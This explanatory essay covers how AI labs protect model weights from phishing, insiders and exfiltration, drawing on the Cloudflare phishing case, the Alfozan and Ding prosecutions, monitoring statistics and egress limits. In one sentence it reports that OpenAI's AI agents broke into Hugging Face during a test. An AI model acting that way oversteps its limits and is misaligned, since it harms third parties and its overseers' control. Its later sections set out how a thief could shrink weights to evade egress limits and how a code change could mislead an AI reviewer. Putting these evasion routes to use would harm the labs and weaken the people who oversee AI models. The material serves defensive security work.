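The internet security company Cloudflare (2022) described a relay attack on its staff. On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees received text messages in less than a minute. The messages linked to cloudflare-okta.com, which imitated the page where staff log in through Okta, Cloudflare's single sign-on provider. The attackers had registered the address less than 40 minutes earlier, so Cloudflare's monitoring for imitation sites had not yet found it. The fake page sent what people typed to the attackers and then asked for a one-time code.

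Three Cloudflare employees entered their usernames and passwords on a phishing page. The attackers tried these on the genuine login page but could not get past the security key, which Cloudflare required for every application. The company's logs contain login attempts that had the correct password but failed at this step, which is strong evidence that the keys, rather than these employees' judgement, stopped the attackers.

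Cloudflare believed that the same attack would have breached most organisations. A very similar attack breached Twilio, a communications company, at about the same time. Cloudflare's account does not describe how Twilio's staff logged in, so the two cases are not a clean comparison of companies with and without security keys.

Reports from staff also helped. The first arrived about a minute after the phishing messages, and Cloudflare warned all employees within nine minutes. The hosting provider took the fake site down after 37 minutes, and Cloudflare reset the leaked passwords 11 minutes later. Even this fast response could protect only colleagues who had not yet opened the link, because an attacker relaying one-time codes needs only seconds. The first victims depended on their security keys.

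Cloudflare did not reprimand the three employees. It argues that people who expect blame will hide their mistakes, depriving the security team of the early warning that reports provide.

Google had also introduced security keys for its staff, and Cloudflare wrote that neither company had seen a successful phishing attack since introducing them. The account of Google's experience is second-hand, and a company can count only the attacks it discovers. Cloudflare also sells some of the products it credits for its defence. The claim is still credible because it fits how the keys work and the failed logins of July 2022.

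### What security keys leave open

A security key shows that someone holding it logged in through the genuine page. It does not protect the session afterwards or stop an attacker who can avoid the login. Each gap needs its own remedy, and most remedies make work less convenient.

| What the attacker does | Main remedy | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Steals a session token | Tie the session to one device; end sessions sooner | Little for device binding; more logins with shorter sessions |
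| Persuades the help desk to reset a login | Call back on a known number and make a second check | Hours without access after losing a key |
| Gets an employee to approve a harmful application | Allow only reviewed applications, with narrow permissions | Waiting for approval of new tools |
| Gets an employee to install harmful software | Lock down laptops and run only approved programs | Less freedom to install and test software |
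| Phishes a supplier's staff | Require security keys and share less data | Fewer suppliers to choose from and slower purchasing |

#### Stolen sessions

Browsers keep session tokens in small files called cookies. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* explains that cookies stolen by malware keep working even after the malware is gone. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) says that software alone can't reliably prevent this theft on any operating system, because sophisticated malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies.

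Device Bound Session Credentials make a stolen cookie expire before it is of much use. When an employee logs in, a security chip in the laptop creates a key pair, and the site stores the public key. The site then issues short-lived cookies. To get a new one, the browser must prove it still has access to the private key, which can't leave the chip. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but can't renew it.

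Employees hardly notice this protection, since the browser renews the cookies in the background. Most of the work falls on websites, which have to add support for it. Google released the feature in Chrome for Windows in April 2026 and planned to support Macs later. By late May it was on by default for users of Google's office software in Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026).

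Device binding still has important gaps. Ackerman and colleagues were still developing a way to keep every session opened through single sign-on tied to the original device, which companies that use single sign-on need. They report a significant reduction in session theft but give no figure. Device binding also can't stop malware from misusing a session on the employee's own laptop, where the chip is available. Ending sessions after a few hours limits the damage from ordinary stolen cookies, but employees have to log in more often.

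#### Account recovery

A help desk needs a second check besides calling the employee back, because an attacker may have taken over the employee's phone number. Someone who knows the employee can confirm the request, or the employee can collect a new key in person.

Recovering a company account through a personal email account or phone is risky because the company doesn't control how well the employee protects it. Ladish and Heim noted that Lapsus$, a group that broke into the chip company NVIDIA, often went through personal accounts to reach the second login step for company accounts.

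Stricter account recovery is a nuisance for employees who have lost a key, but a spare key avoids most of the trouble. Suppose 200 people in a company of 1,000 lose a key each year and a strict reset takes each of them four working hours, for a total of 800 hours. If everyone registers two keys at the start and the spare solves nine cases in ten, the total falls to 80 hours. The help desk also handles far fewer resets, so an unexpected request stands out more.

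#### Applications and installed software

Security keys can't stop an employee from approving a harmful application, because the employee has logged in properly on the genuine site. Allowing only reviewed applications with narrow permissions reduces this risk. But the review delays researchers who want to try a new coding tool, and a tool that can see only one project may be less useful.

The attack on Cloudflare also had a stage that did not depend on the login. Once a victim entered a password and code, the fake page would start downloading AnyDesk, a remote-control program. If the victim had installed it, the attackers could have controlled a laptop on which the victim was already logged in. None of Cloudflare's staff reached this stage, and the company says its security software would have blocked the installation.

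AnyDesk is a legitimate product, so a defence that looks only for known malware may let it through. Allowlisting avoids this problem by letting a laptop run only programs the company has approved. It works best when employees can't change the laptop's security settings.

Allowlisting is harder to apply in AI research because researchers constantly write and run new code. An allowlist may approve Python, which much of this code uses, without checking each script that Python runs. An attacker can then get around the allowlist by persuading a researcher to run a harmful script. One compromise is to enforce a strict allowlist on laptops and run experiments on separate servers, though this is less convenient.

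Smaller organisations can get much of this protection without building it themselves. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's essay, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, recommended Google's managed accounts, its stronger account protection and Chromebooks, which are laptops built around a web browser. The commenter guessed that this setup, together with Google's cloud servers, would provide 80% to 90% of the practical protection that Google's own staff have. If that is right, the first large improvement may be fairly cheap.

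### What Anthropic says it uses

Anthropic described its defences in May 2025, when it introduced stricter security to protect its model weights. Staff use hardware keys with single sign-on, and their sessions time out. The company manages the configuration of their laptops, monitors the devices' health and uses allowlisting. It says only that allowlisting and its detection software together block "less sophisticated malware". An employee also needs a second person's approval to access model weights. Anthropic counts these measures among more than 100 controls.

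Partners that run Anthropic's models on their own systems have to provide equivalent protection, including multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two proofs of identity to log in. How well this protects against phishing depends on the method the partner chooses. A password with a one-time code meets the requirement, but a relay attack like the one on Cloudflare would defeat it. A contract meant to stop phishing needs to specify security keys or another method tied to the site's address.

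Anthropic designed these defences against criminals, corporate spies and less targeted state attacks, and excluded state operations aimed specifically at the company. It acknowledged that its controls still had exceptions and bypasses, and listed reducing them as future work. Even a few exceptions can matter. If 995 of a company's 1,000 accounts require a security key, an attacker who finds the other five may need only a password.

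## Planted, recruited and disloyal staff

A security key proves that a login comes from the account's owner, so it doesn't prevent theft by the owner. An insider has a genuine key, a laptop that the company set up, and colleagues who expect to see them working on the files. Tying sessions to one device doesn't stop an insider either, because the insider is using the approved device.

Insider threats arise in four main ways. An applicant gets a job under an invented or borrowed identity. An outsider recruits a current employee with money, friendship or the offer of a better job. A government or criminal group coerces an employee by threatening their relatives or their right to stay in a country. An employee who is about to leave takes files, perhaps to start a business, with no outsider involved. In each case, the login system records the activity as normal work by a real member of staff.

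### False applicants

Anthropic stated in its 2026 filing for a stock market listing that people have tried to get jobs there under false identities, and that it expects more attempts (quoted in Constantin (2026), *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Companies that go public usually disclose a long list of risks, as a finance professor pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so a warning in such a filing is often weak evidence that anything has happened. This one is stronger evidence because Anthropic is describing past events to investors, who could sue over a false statement. The quoted sentence does not specify how many attempts there were, who was behind them, or whether any of the applicants got a job.

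Authentication doesn't stop someone hired under another person's name and career history, because the company registers a security key to them and every later login is technically genuine. The company's best chance of catching them is during hiring, when it can compare an identity document with the person in the room, check that the same person attended each interview, and contact former employers through phone numbers it found itself.

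These checks do nothing against a planted applicant who uses their real name. Someone with a genuine degree and good references will have their documents in order even if they intend to pass on what they learn in the job.

### Recruitment and coercion

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been briefing its staff on how foreign intelligence services might approach them. In one scenario, according to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, a stranger at a San Francisco playground chats with an OpenAI employee about their children and gradually turns to the employee's job. The early conversations break no rules, and by the time the stranger asks for something sensitive, the employee may see it as a favour to a friend.

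Trainers also describe how intelligence operatives pursued a US diplomat in Russia. According to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*, they sent a woman with champagne to his hotel room, and when he turned her away, they sent another woman and then a young man. One refusal does not end the risk, because a recruiter can try a different approach or move on to a colleague.

OpenAI reportedly told staff not to wear clothes with the company's logo in public, to use privacy screens on trains and buses, and to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case spies had recruited cleaning or kitchen staff. Employees at Anthropic and Google have reportedly received similar warnings. These warnings show what the companies fear, but they are not evidence that spies have targeted their staff in any of these ways. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, has said he is 90% certain that spies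 have already infiltrated the big AI labs. NDTV's report gives no evidence for that figure, so it is best treated as his opinion.

Firmer evidence comes from elsewhere in the technology industry. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. Prosecutors accused a second former employee, Ali Alzabarah, of similar conduct, but he had left the United States before they could charge him. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* mentions both cases. The officials wanted information about users rather than technology, but the same method would work equally well for research secrets.

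Coercion can work on an employee who has no wish to harm the company. Someone whose parents live in an authoritarian country may comply if officials there threaten the parents. An employee on a work visa may also fear that if they tell the company about a threat, they will lose their job and their right to stay in the country. Anthropic warns in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join. None of the cases described here involves proven coercion, but victims have strong reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that coercion doesn't happen.

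Unlike a willing spy, a coerced employee may want help. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide to what developers should tell regulators, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) ask whether staff who believe someone is targeting them can report it confidentially. Such a channel is only useful if employees trust that they won't lose their jobs for using it. A company could promise legal help with visas and could move the person to less sensitive work at the same pay.

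### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company identified an employee it thought was responsible and contacted the FBI. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October, and the company dismissed him.

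Prosecutors charged him with using or attempting to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. They have not charged him with espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty.

National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* summarises the criminal complaint. It alleges that:

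- someone placed the device around 28 September;
- Alfozan had searched an internal tool for meeting rooms and executives' locations;
- a chatbot account in his wife's name, which investigators linked to him, contained questions about building and hiding recorders;
- on 5 October cameras filmed him checking behind the television, in a room he had no permission to enter; and
- later that day security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left unattended.

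The evidence about Saudi Arabia comes mainly from prosecutors' arguments for keeping him in custody. They said a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project there, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and child to fly home. They wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. The complaint does not establish that the Saudi government directed or took part in the recording. His lawyers pointed out that he was applying for US citizenship and had an interview scheduled for November.

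Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan in October but changed his mind on 24 November and set a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said at the hearing, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. A week earlier, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked as a foreign agent. But at the hearing they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, because an engineer may have such material for his job.

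The case was still at an early stage in December. A trial was expected in January, although the defendant's lawyers planned to ask for a delay, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). On 25 November the government asked to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December.

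If the allegations are true, OpenAI found this device after only about two days. But prosecutors said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. If so, he had been recording for some time before anyone noticed. OpenAI said it had no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays a report by Fortune. But someone can record valuable information spoken in meetings without such access, and the login records would show nothing unusual.

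### Linwei Ding and other departing employees

Linwei Ding's case has gone much further through the courts. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service, and continued for almost a year. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses in its AI supercomputers. They would have been useful to anyone who wanted to build a system for training large models, though they were not model weights.

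Within months of Linwei Ding's first upload of stolen Google files, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential backers that it could replicate and upgrade Google's platform. Prosecutors said he hid both connections from Google, and that an intern used his identification card while he was in China so that he appeared to be at the office. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

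In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, is now out of date. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of espionage because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

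On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Even so, a year in prison may not do much to deter someone who expects to build a company on stolen research.

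In his August ruling, the same judge had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This should worry a security team more than a theft by a master spy would, because the engineer still uploaded hundreds of files over nearly a year and was still working at Google seven months after the last upload. A careful insider with a state's help would presumably do better.

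Two similar cases are accusations and should not count as evidence in the way that Ding's conviction does. A federal indictment accuses Samaneh Ghandali, a former Google engineer, of sending hundreds of files, including trade secrets, to channels on an outside messaging platform. The US Department of Justice says Google trade secrets from these channels later turned up on personal devices and on work devices at two other companies. In August 2025, xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

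Departing employees are hard to stop because they often take files they are authorized to read. A company can review a person's downloads when they resign, but an employee can plan the theft before resigning, and Ding had finished uploading months before he left. Employees also leave with what they know, and much of that is ordinary professional experience they are entitled to use elsewhere.

### What vetting checks

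Vetting is meant to establish who a person is and whether anything in their life makes them a likely insider threat. A private employer can confirm identity, education and past jobs, speak to references, search court records and ask about outside business interests. A US government security clearance goes further, mainly because the state has powers and records that a company does not.

| What the check covers | Private employer | US government clearance |
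|---|---|---|
| Career and character | Documents, references and public records | The same, plus interviews with neighbours, colleagues and friends |
| Money and crime | Court records and credit reports, within legal limits | Law-enforcement databases and wider access to financial records |
| Foreign contacts | Mostly what the candidate chooses to tell | Compulsory disclosure, with searches of intelligence files |
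| Lie-detector tests | Illegal for most private employers | Required by some agencies |
| False answers | Dismissal | Possible prosecution |

AI companies can't simply require all their staff to hold a security clearance. A government agency has to sponsor each clearance, the work has to involve classified information, and candidates normally have to be US citizens.

A clearance would not solve the problem. Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. Vetting also covers only what a person has done by the time of the check. Google hired Ding in 2019, three years before his first upload, so a background check then could not have revealed ties to companies he had not yet joined or founded. Repeating the check every few years helps, as does requiring staff to declare outside jobs, but Ding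 allegedly concealed his.

Some developers have responded by hiring people who used to do this work for the government. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing a person familiar with each company's plans, that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. Constantin's summary of the FT report adds that Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025, and that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, who was twice a deputy director of the CIA.

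These recruits know how intelligence services choose and approach their targets, and some will have investigated spies. They no longer have their old powers, so a former CIA officer at Anthropic can't look up a candidate in the CIA's files or get a warrant for someone's bank records. But they may know whom to call at the FBI, which makes it easier to report a suspicion early and receive warnings in return.

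It is unclear how much protection all this provides. Anthropic told the FT that it has strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. But in a February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, it said that its security standard for protecting model weights did not cover sophisticated insiders, because stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made. Delaney and colleagues are writing about insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service. The hiring may be part of an effort to close that gap.

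### Monitoring and its false alarms

Insider-risk monitoring software compares each employee's activity with their own past behaviour or with that of colleagues in similar jobs. It might flag someone who downloads far more files than usual, opens projects unrelated to their work, sends documents to a personal account or enters the building at odd hours. A person then reviews the flag and decides whether to investigate.

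The trouble is that insiders are rare, so even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that a company has 5,000 staff and that five of them are insiders. Its monitoring detects 90% of insiders and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It will flag four or five insiders (4.5 on average) and about 50 innocent people, since 1% of 4,995 is 49.95. The chance that a flagged person is an insider is therefore:

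P(insider, given a flag) = 4.5 / (4.5 + 49.95) ≈ 8%

So about 11 in every 12 flagged people have done nothing wrong. A manager who hears that the system is "99% accurate" on honest staff could easily treat a flag as near-proof of guilt. Even if the company had no insiders, the system would still flag 50 people.

A second check greatly improves these odds if it uses different evidence. Suppose it also detects 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, and its errors are independent of the first check's. Of the 50 innocent people flagged by the first check, it would wrongly flag an average of only 0.5.

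In practice the two checks will make some of the same mistakes. A researcher who works with a team in Singapore may have good reasons to log in at night and download large files. A reviewer who studies the same logs will also find this suspicious, unless they check the project's schedule, which explains it. The table includes a case in which the second check clears only 70% of the innocent people. Its last row shows the results if the company instead monitors just 200 people with sensitive access, one of whom is an insider.

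| Method | Insiders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on 5,000 staff | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Independent second check | 4.05 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Second check that clears 70% of innocent people | 4.05 | 15 | 21% |
| One check on 200 staff with sensitive access | 0.9 | 2 | 31% |

The second check wrongly clears some insiders. With one check, the company misses an average of 0.5 of its five insiders. If it drops every case that the second check clears, it misses 0.95, nearly twice as many. It can reduce this number by keeping a closer watch on people whose cases remain doubtful, without accusing them of anything.

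The example also overstates how well the software is likely to work. Nobody knows how many insiders an AI company has, and a 90% detection rate is hard to believe for someone who takes only files they normally read. At a detection rate of 30%, the system would flag one or two insiders alongside the same 50 innocent people, and only 3% of the people flagged would be insiders. An insider may also feed the system false data. If the prosecutors' account is correct, Google's badge records showed Ding at the office when he was in China, because a badge reader identifies only the card.

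False alarms also build up over time. If the system flagged a random 1% of innocent staff each month, about 11% of them, or nearly 570 people, would be flagged at least once within a year. If it flagged the same employees every month, fewer people would come under suspicion, but they would be flagged repeatedly.

For these reasons a flag should lead to a quiet question, such as whether the download fits the person's current project, and not straight to a suspension. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers tell regulators how many people were flagged in each period, as far as employment and privacy law allows. That number would be more useful if companies also reported how many of the flags were justified. The guide recommends sending this information confidentially, because a detailed description of the monitoring would help an insider avoid it. The public would still have little way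 to judge how well the monitoring works.

### Objections to vetting and monitoring

Critics of tighter vetting can point out that AI research depends on an international workforce. Ding and Alfozan had both lived in the United States for over a decade and become permanent residents. A rule limiting lab jobs to citizens would have kept them out, along with many honest researchers, some of whom would go to work for rivals abroad. It would not have excluded Abouammo, who was a US citizen.

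Nationality is a poor test even if foreign governments concentrate on their own citizens. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 staff come from countries whose governments spy on AI companies, and three of the five insiders are among them. Treating the whole group as suspect would cast suspicion on 997 innocent people and miss the other two insiders. A company does better to base its checks on what a job gives access to, with the strictest for everyone who can reach the weights, whatever their nationality.

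Applying the same rules to all staff answers part of the worry about discrimination. US law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, and often because of their citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires it. But even when the rules are the same for everyone, software that flags logins from abroad or calls to foreign numbers will pick out staff with families overseas far more often. The company can test for this by comparing how often its system wrongly flags different groups, and can drop a signal that produces many false alarms among one group and catches nobody.

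Monitoring may also damage the trust that security depends on. Staff who think the company is looking for traitors may be slower to admit that they lost a laptop or told a stranger too much, which would undo the benefit of a no-blame policy like Cloudflare's. Monitoring would be easier to accept if the company limited it to work systems and offices and told staff what it records. Telling staff would also show an insider what to avoid, so a reasonable compromise is to disclose the kinds of data collected but not the thresholds that trigger a flag.

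Monitoring designed to catch spies can also flag whistleblowers, because an employee who believes their company is hiding a danger may also collect internal documents and contact someone outside. Employees have repeatedly criticised OpenAI's approach to regulation, and Coxon became known for his public warnings about safety at the labs. A company could use the same monitoring to find out who has been talking to journalists, and staff may keep quiet even if they only suspect that it would.

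Defenders of monitoring can reply that the law already distinguishes whistleblowers from disloyal staff. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. A company can also exclude messages to regulators and lawyers from its monitoring, and have its insider-risk team report to someone other than the executives a whistleblower might accuse. These safeguards do not cover everyone who speaks to the press, and employees usually cannot verify that the company follows them. An outside auditor with access to the list of investigations could check whether the company's critics appear on it unusually often.

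## Limiting who can reach the weights and how fast they can leave

Vetting and monitoring will miss some insiders, and a convincing message will sometimes fool honest staff. A company can prepare for both by limiting how much any one person can take. It can give fewer people access to the weights, require a second person's approval, and slow the flow of data out of its network. Research ideas need a different approach because employees can remember them without copying any files.

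### Fewer people with access

Suppose each employee independently has a 0.1% chance of being an insider. The chance that at least one of *n* people with access is an insider is then 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 63% if 1,000 people can reach the weights, and about 5% if only 50 can.

Nobody knows the true rate, but whatever it is, cutting the number of people with access to a twentieth also cuts the expected number of insiders among them to a twentieth, in this case from 1 to 0.05. The benefit is smaller if insiders try harder than other staff to get onto the list, as a planted employee would. The 50 people who remain also become obvious targets for anyone trying to recruit an insider, so they need the closest vetting.

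RAND noted in 2024 that most uses of a model's weights don't require free access to read them in full, so copy-resistant interfaces can protect them. Such an interface lets a researcher prompt or test the model and see the results without receiving the weights. But some jobs, such as studying how a model works internally, may require examining the weights themselves. For these, a company has to give researchers direct access or build them narrower tools.

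Time limits reduce access further. If 50 people each need direct access for four hours a week, and their permission expires after each use, an average of 1.2 people will have access at any moment. An attacker who takes over one of their accounts will usually be unable to reach the weights. Time limits are less effective against an insider, who can wait until their work next requires access.

Programs need access too, including the systems that serve the model to customers, the jobs that make backups, and AI agents working with an employee's permissions. A company that counts only people will underestimate how many accounts an attacker could use.

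### A second person's approval

Anthropic introduced two-party authorisation for its weights as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter set of protections it first applied to a model in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

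If a theft requires two insiders, the relevant figure is the chance that the 50 people with access include at least two. To find it, subtract the chance of having none and the chance of having exactly one:

P(at least two) = 1 − 0.999^50 − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49 ≈ 0.12%

This is about 40 times lower than the chance of at least one insider. In a group of 1,000, the chance of at least two is still about 26%, so two-party authorisation works far better once a company has cut the number of people with access.

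The calculation assumes that insiders are independent. Two independent insiders might never find out about each other, which would make the true risk lower than 0.12%. But an insider may recruit a friend, and an intelligence service that has placed one person may place another. If an insider who would otherwise be alone had a 10% chance of having such an accomplice in the group, the risk would rise to about 0.6%.

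Honest approvers can also let a theft through. Almost every request they see is legitimate, so they may get used to approving without checking. The table shows how this affects the risk of theft in the group of 50, assuming that two insiders working together always succeed and that a lone insider needs an honest colleague's approval. Without an approval rule, the risk would be 4.9%.

| Share of improper requests that an honest approver lets through | Risk if the insider gets one attempt | Risk if the insider gets ten attempts |
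|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 0.36% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

If approvers let through one improper request in five and an insider can keep asking, the rule removes only about a tenth of the risk. A company therefore has to treat a refusal as a warning and investigate it before the same person can ask someone else. Making requests specific also helps. An approver can't check a reason like "debugging", but can check a request to run a named program on a named server, especially if the system then allows nothing else.

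Deception is harder to guard against because it requires no insider. An attacker who controls an employee's laptop can wait for the employee to touch their security key and then file a request in their name. The approver sees a real colleague's account and a plausible reason. Calling the colleague would expose this trick, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had deceived both people with the same story, such as an urgent order to move the weights to a new data centre. Choosing approvers at random from another team stops an insider from picking a friend, but they may understand the request less well.

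Anyone who can change the approval software without review can get around the rule. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures address this in the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviews, every change carries a cryptographic signature identifying its author, and designated teams are responsible for the critical parts. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but an attacker could write a change to mislead an AI reviewer, so the code that controls access to the weights still needs careful human review.

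### How egress limits slow a thief

An attacker who gets past these controls still has to move the weights out. The time this takes is the file size divided by the connection speed. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits. Moving it out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second.

| Speed limit | Time to copy the weights | Time to copy 100 kilobytes of research code |
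|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | Under 0.001 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 0.008 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 0.08 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.8 seconds |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 8 seconds |

This control suits weights because they are much larger than almost anything else that has to leave the same network. A model's answers to its users, for example, are mostly short text. A thief also needs nearly the whole file, since half of the weights would not produce a model that works half as well. The last column shows why the same limit is useless for protecting research code.

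Slowing the transfer gives the security team more time to notice it. Suppose the team has a 5% chance of detecting the transfer each day. The thief's chance of finishing undetected is then 0.95 raised to the power of the number of days the transfer takes. The thief almost always succeeds at 1 gigabit a second, but only about 0.9% of the time at 1 megabit a second.

A speed limit works much less well against an attacker who is good at hiding. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, detection takes nearly three years on average, which is realistic for the most advanced intrusions. The attacker has about a 91% chance of completing the 93-day transfer. A speed limit therefore has to be paired with an alarm that responds to unusual outgoing traffic. Anthropic plans to combine the two by blocking suspicious traffic when it detects unusual bandwidth use.

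### What weakens egress limits

A thief can shrink the file before sending it, mainly by storing each parameter less precisely, as engineers routinely do to make models cheaper to run. At half a byte per parameter, the transfer at 1 megabit a second takes 46 days instead of 93. If the daily chance of detection is 5%, this raises the thief's chance of success from 0.9% to about 9%. At a quarter of a byte, it is about 30%. The model gets worse as precision falls, but a thief may accept that. A company should base its limit on the size of the smallest version still worth stealing.

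The limit also has to be high enough for legitimate traffic. Suppose a company's models produce a million tokens a second for customers, at about four bytes of text per token. That is 32 megabits a second, and a lower limit would cut off users. A thief who could hide the weights in a tenth of this traffic would need about 29 days. Separate limits for each customer make this harder, because the thief would have to spread the data over many accounts.

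Some legitimate transfers are as large as the theft would be. When a company releases a model, it has to send the weights to every data centre that will run it, and it can't wait 93 days for each copy. It therefore needs a fast route exempt from the limit. That route becomes the natural target for a thief, so it should carry only encrypted files to approved destinations, and only after two people have agreed to the transfer.

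Someone who carries the weights out on a drive avoids the network. A trillion bytes fits on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket, and a drive that writes 500 megabytes a second can copy it in about 33 minutes. Labs can guard against this by disabling the ports on servers, controlling who enters the data centre and searching people as they leave. Encrypting the stored weights also makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key.

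A limit on one network doesn't protect copies of the weights held elsewhere. The controls that Anthropic lists for partners who run its models include access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders, but not egress limits. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic's promise to stop corporate spies must cover any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. People disagree about how many of the partners' staff could reach machines that process the weights, so a count of Anthropic's own staff is an incomplete measure of access.

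### What Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted

Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" when it announced them in May 2025, and described them as more experimental than its other ASL-3 measures. It expected to lower them until even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very hard to take the weights before anyone noticed. It did not publish the maximum speed they allow, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. Setting the limits had already made suspicious traffic easier to spot, because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

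The other ASL-3 measures include restrictions on where staff may store weights, automated analysis of security logs, and decoy systems that raise an alarm when an intruder accesses them. Outside experts also simulate attacks. The standard does not aim to protect against insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights.

Later documents show that Anthropic is continuing on this course, but not how far it has got. The February 2026 version of its safety policy keeps the ASL-3 measures for all its models, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy also recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, up to the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. Anthropic removed some details from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. All full-time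 employees, including any who are insider threats, receive the complete version.

These measures don't protect against an intruder who only wants a model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks in spring 2026. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took any weights, and an egress limit would not have stopped the contractors.

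OpenAI began restricting access at about the same time as Anthropic. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the number of staff who could see sensitive information and installed fingerprint scanners. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds that the company's systems blocked outside connections by default, so staff needed approval for each exception. Blocking by default limits where data can go but, unlike an egress limit, not how fast it leaves. Without an egress limit, a thief can still send weights quickly to any approved destination they control, such as a storage account with a cloud company that OpenAI uses.

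OpenAI tightened its systems again in August 2026, after its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that no single compromised system gives access to the internet or to other internal networks. The company also reduced "standing privileges", meaning permissions that stay active when nobody is using them. Later in August, OpenAI said it was "further controlling access to model weights", but did not say how many people had access. It made these changes mainly to contain its models, but a human thief would have to get past the same controls.

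### Protecting weights in hardware

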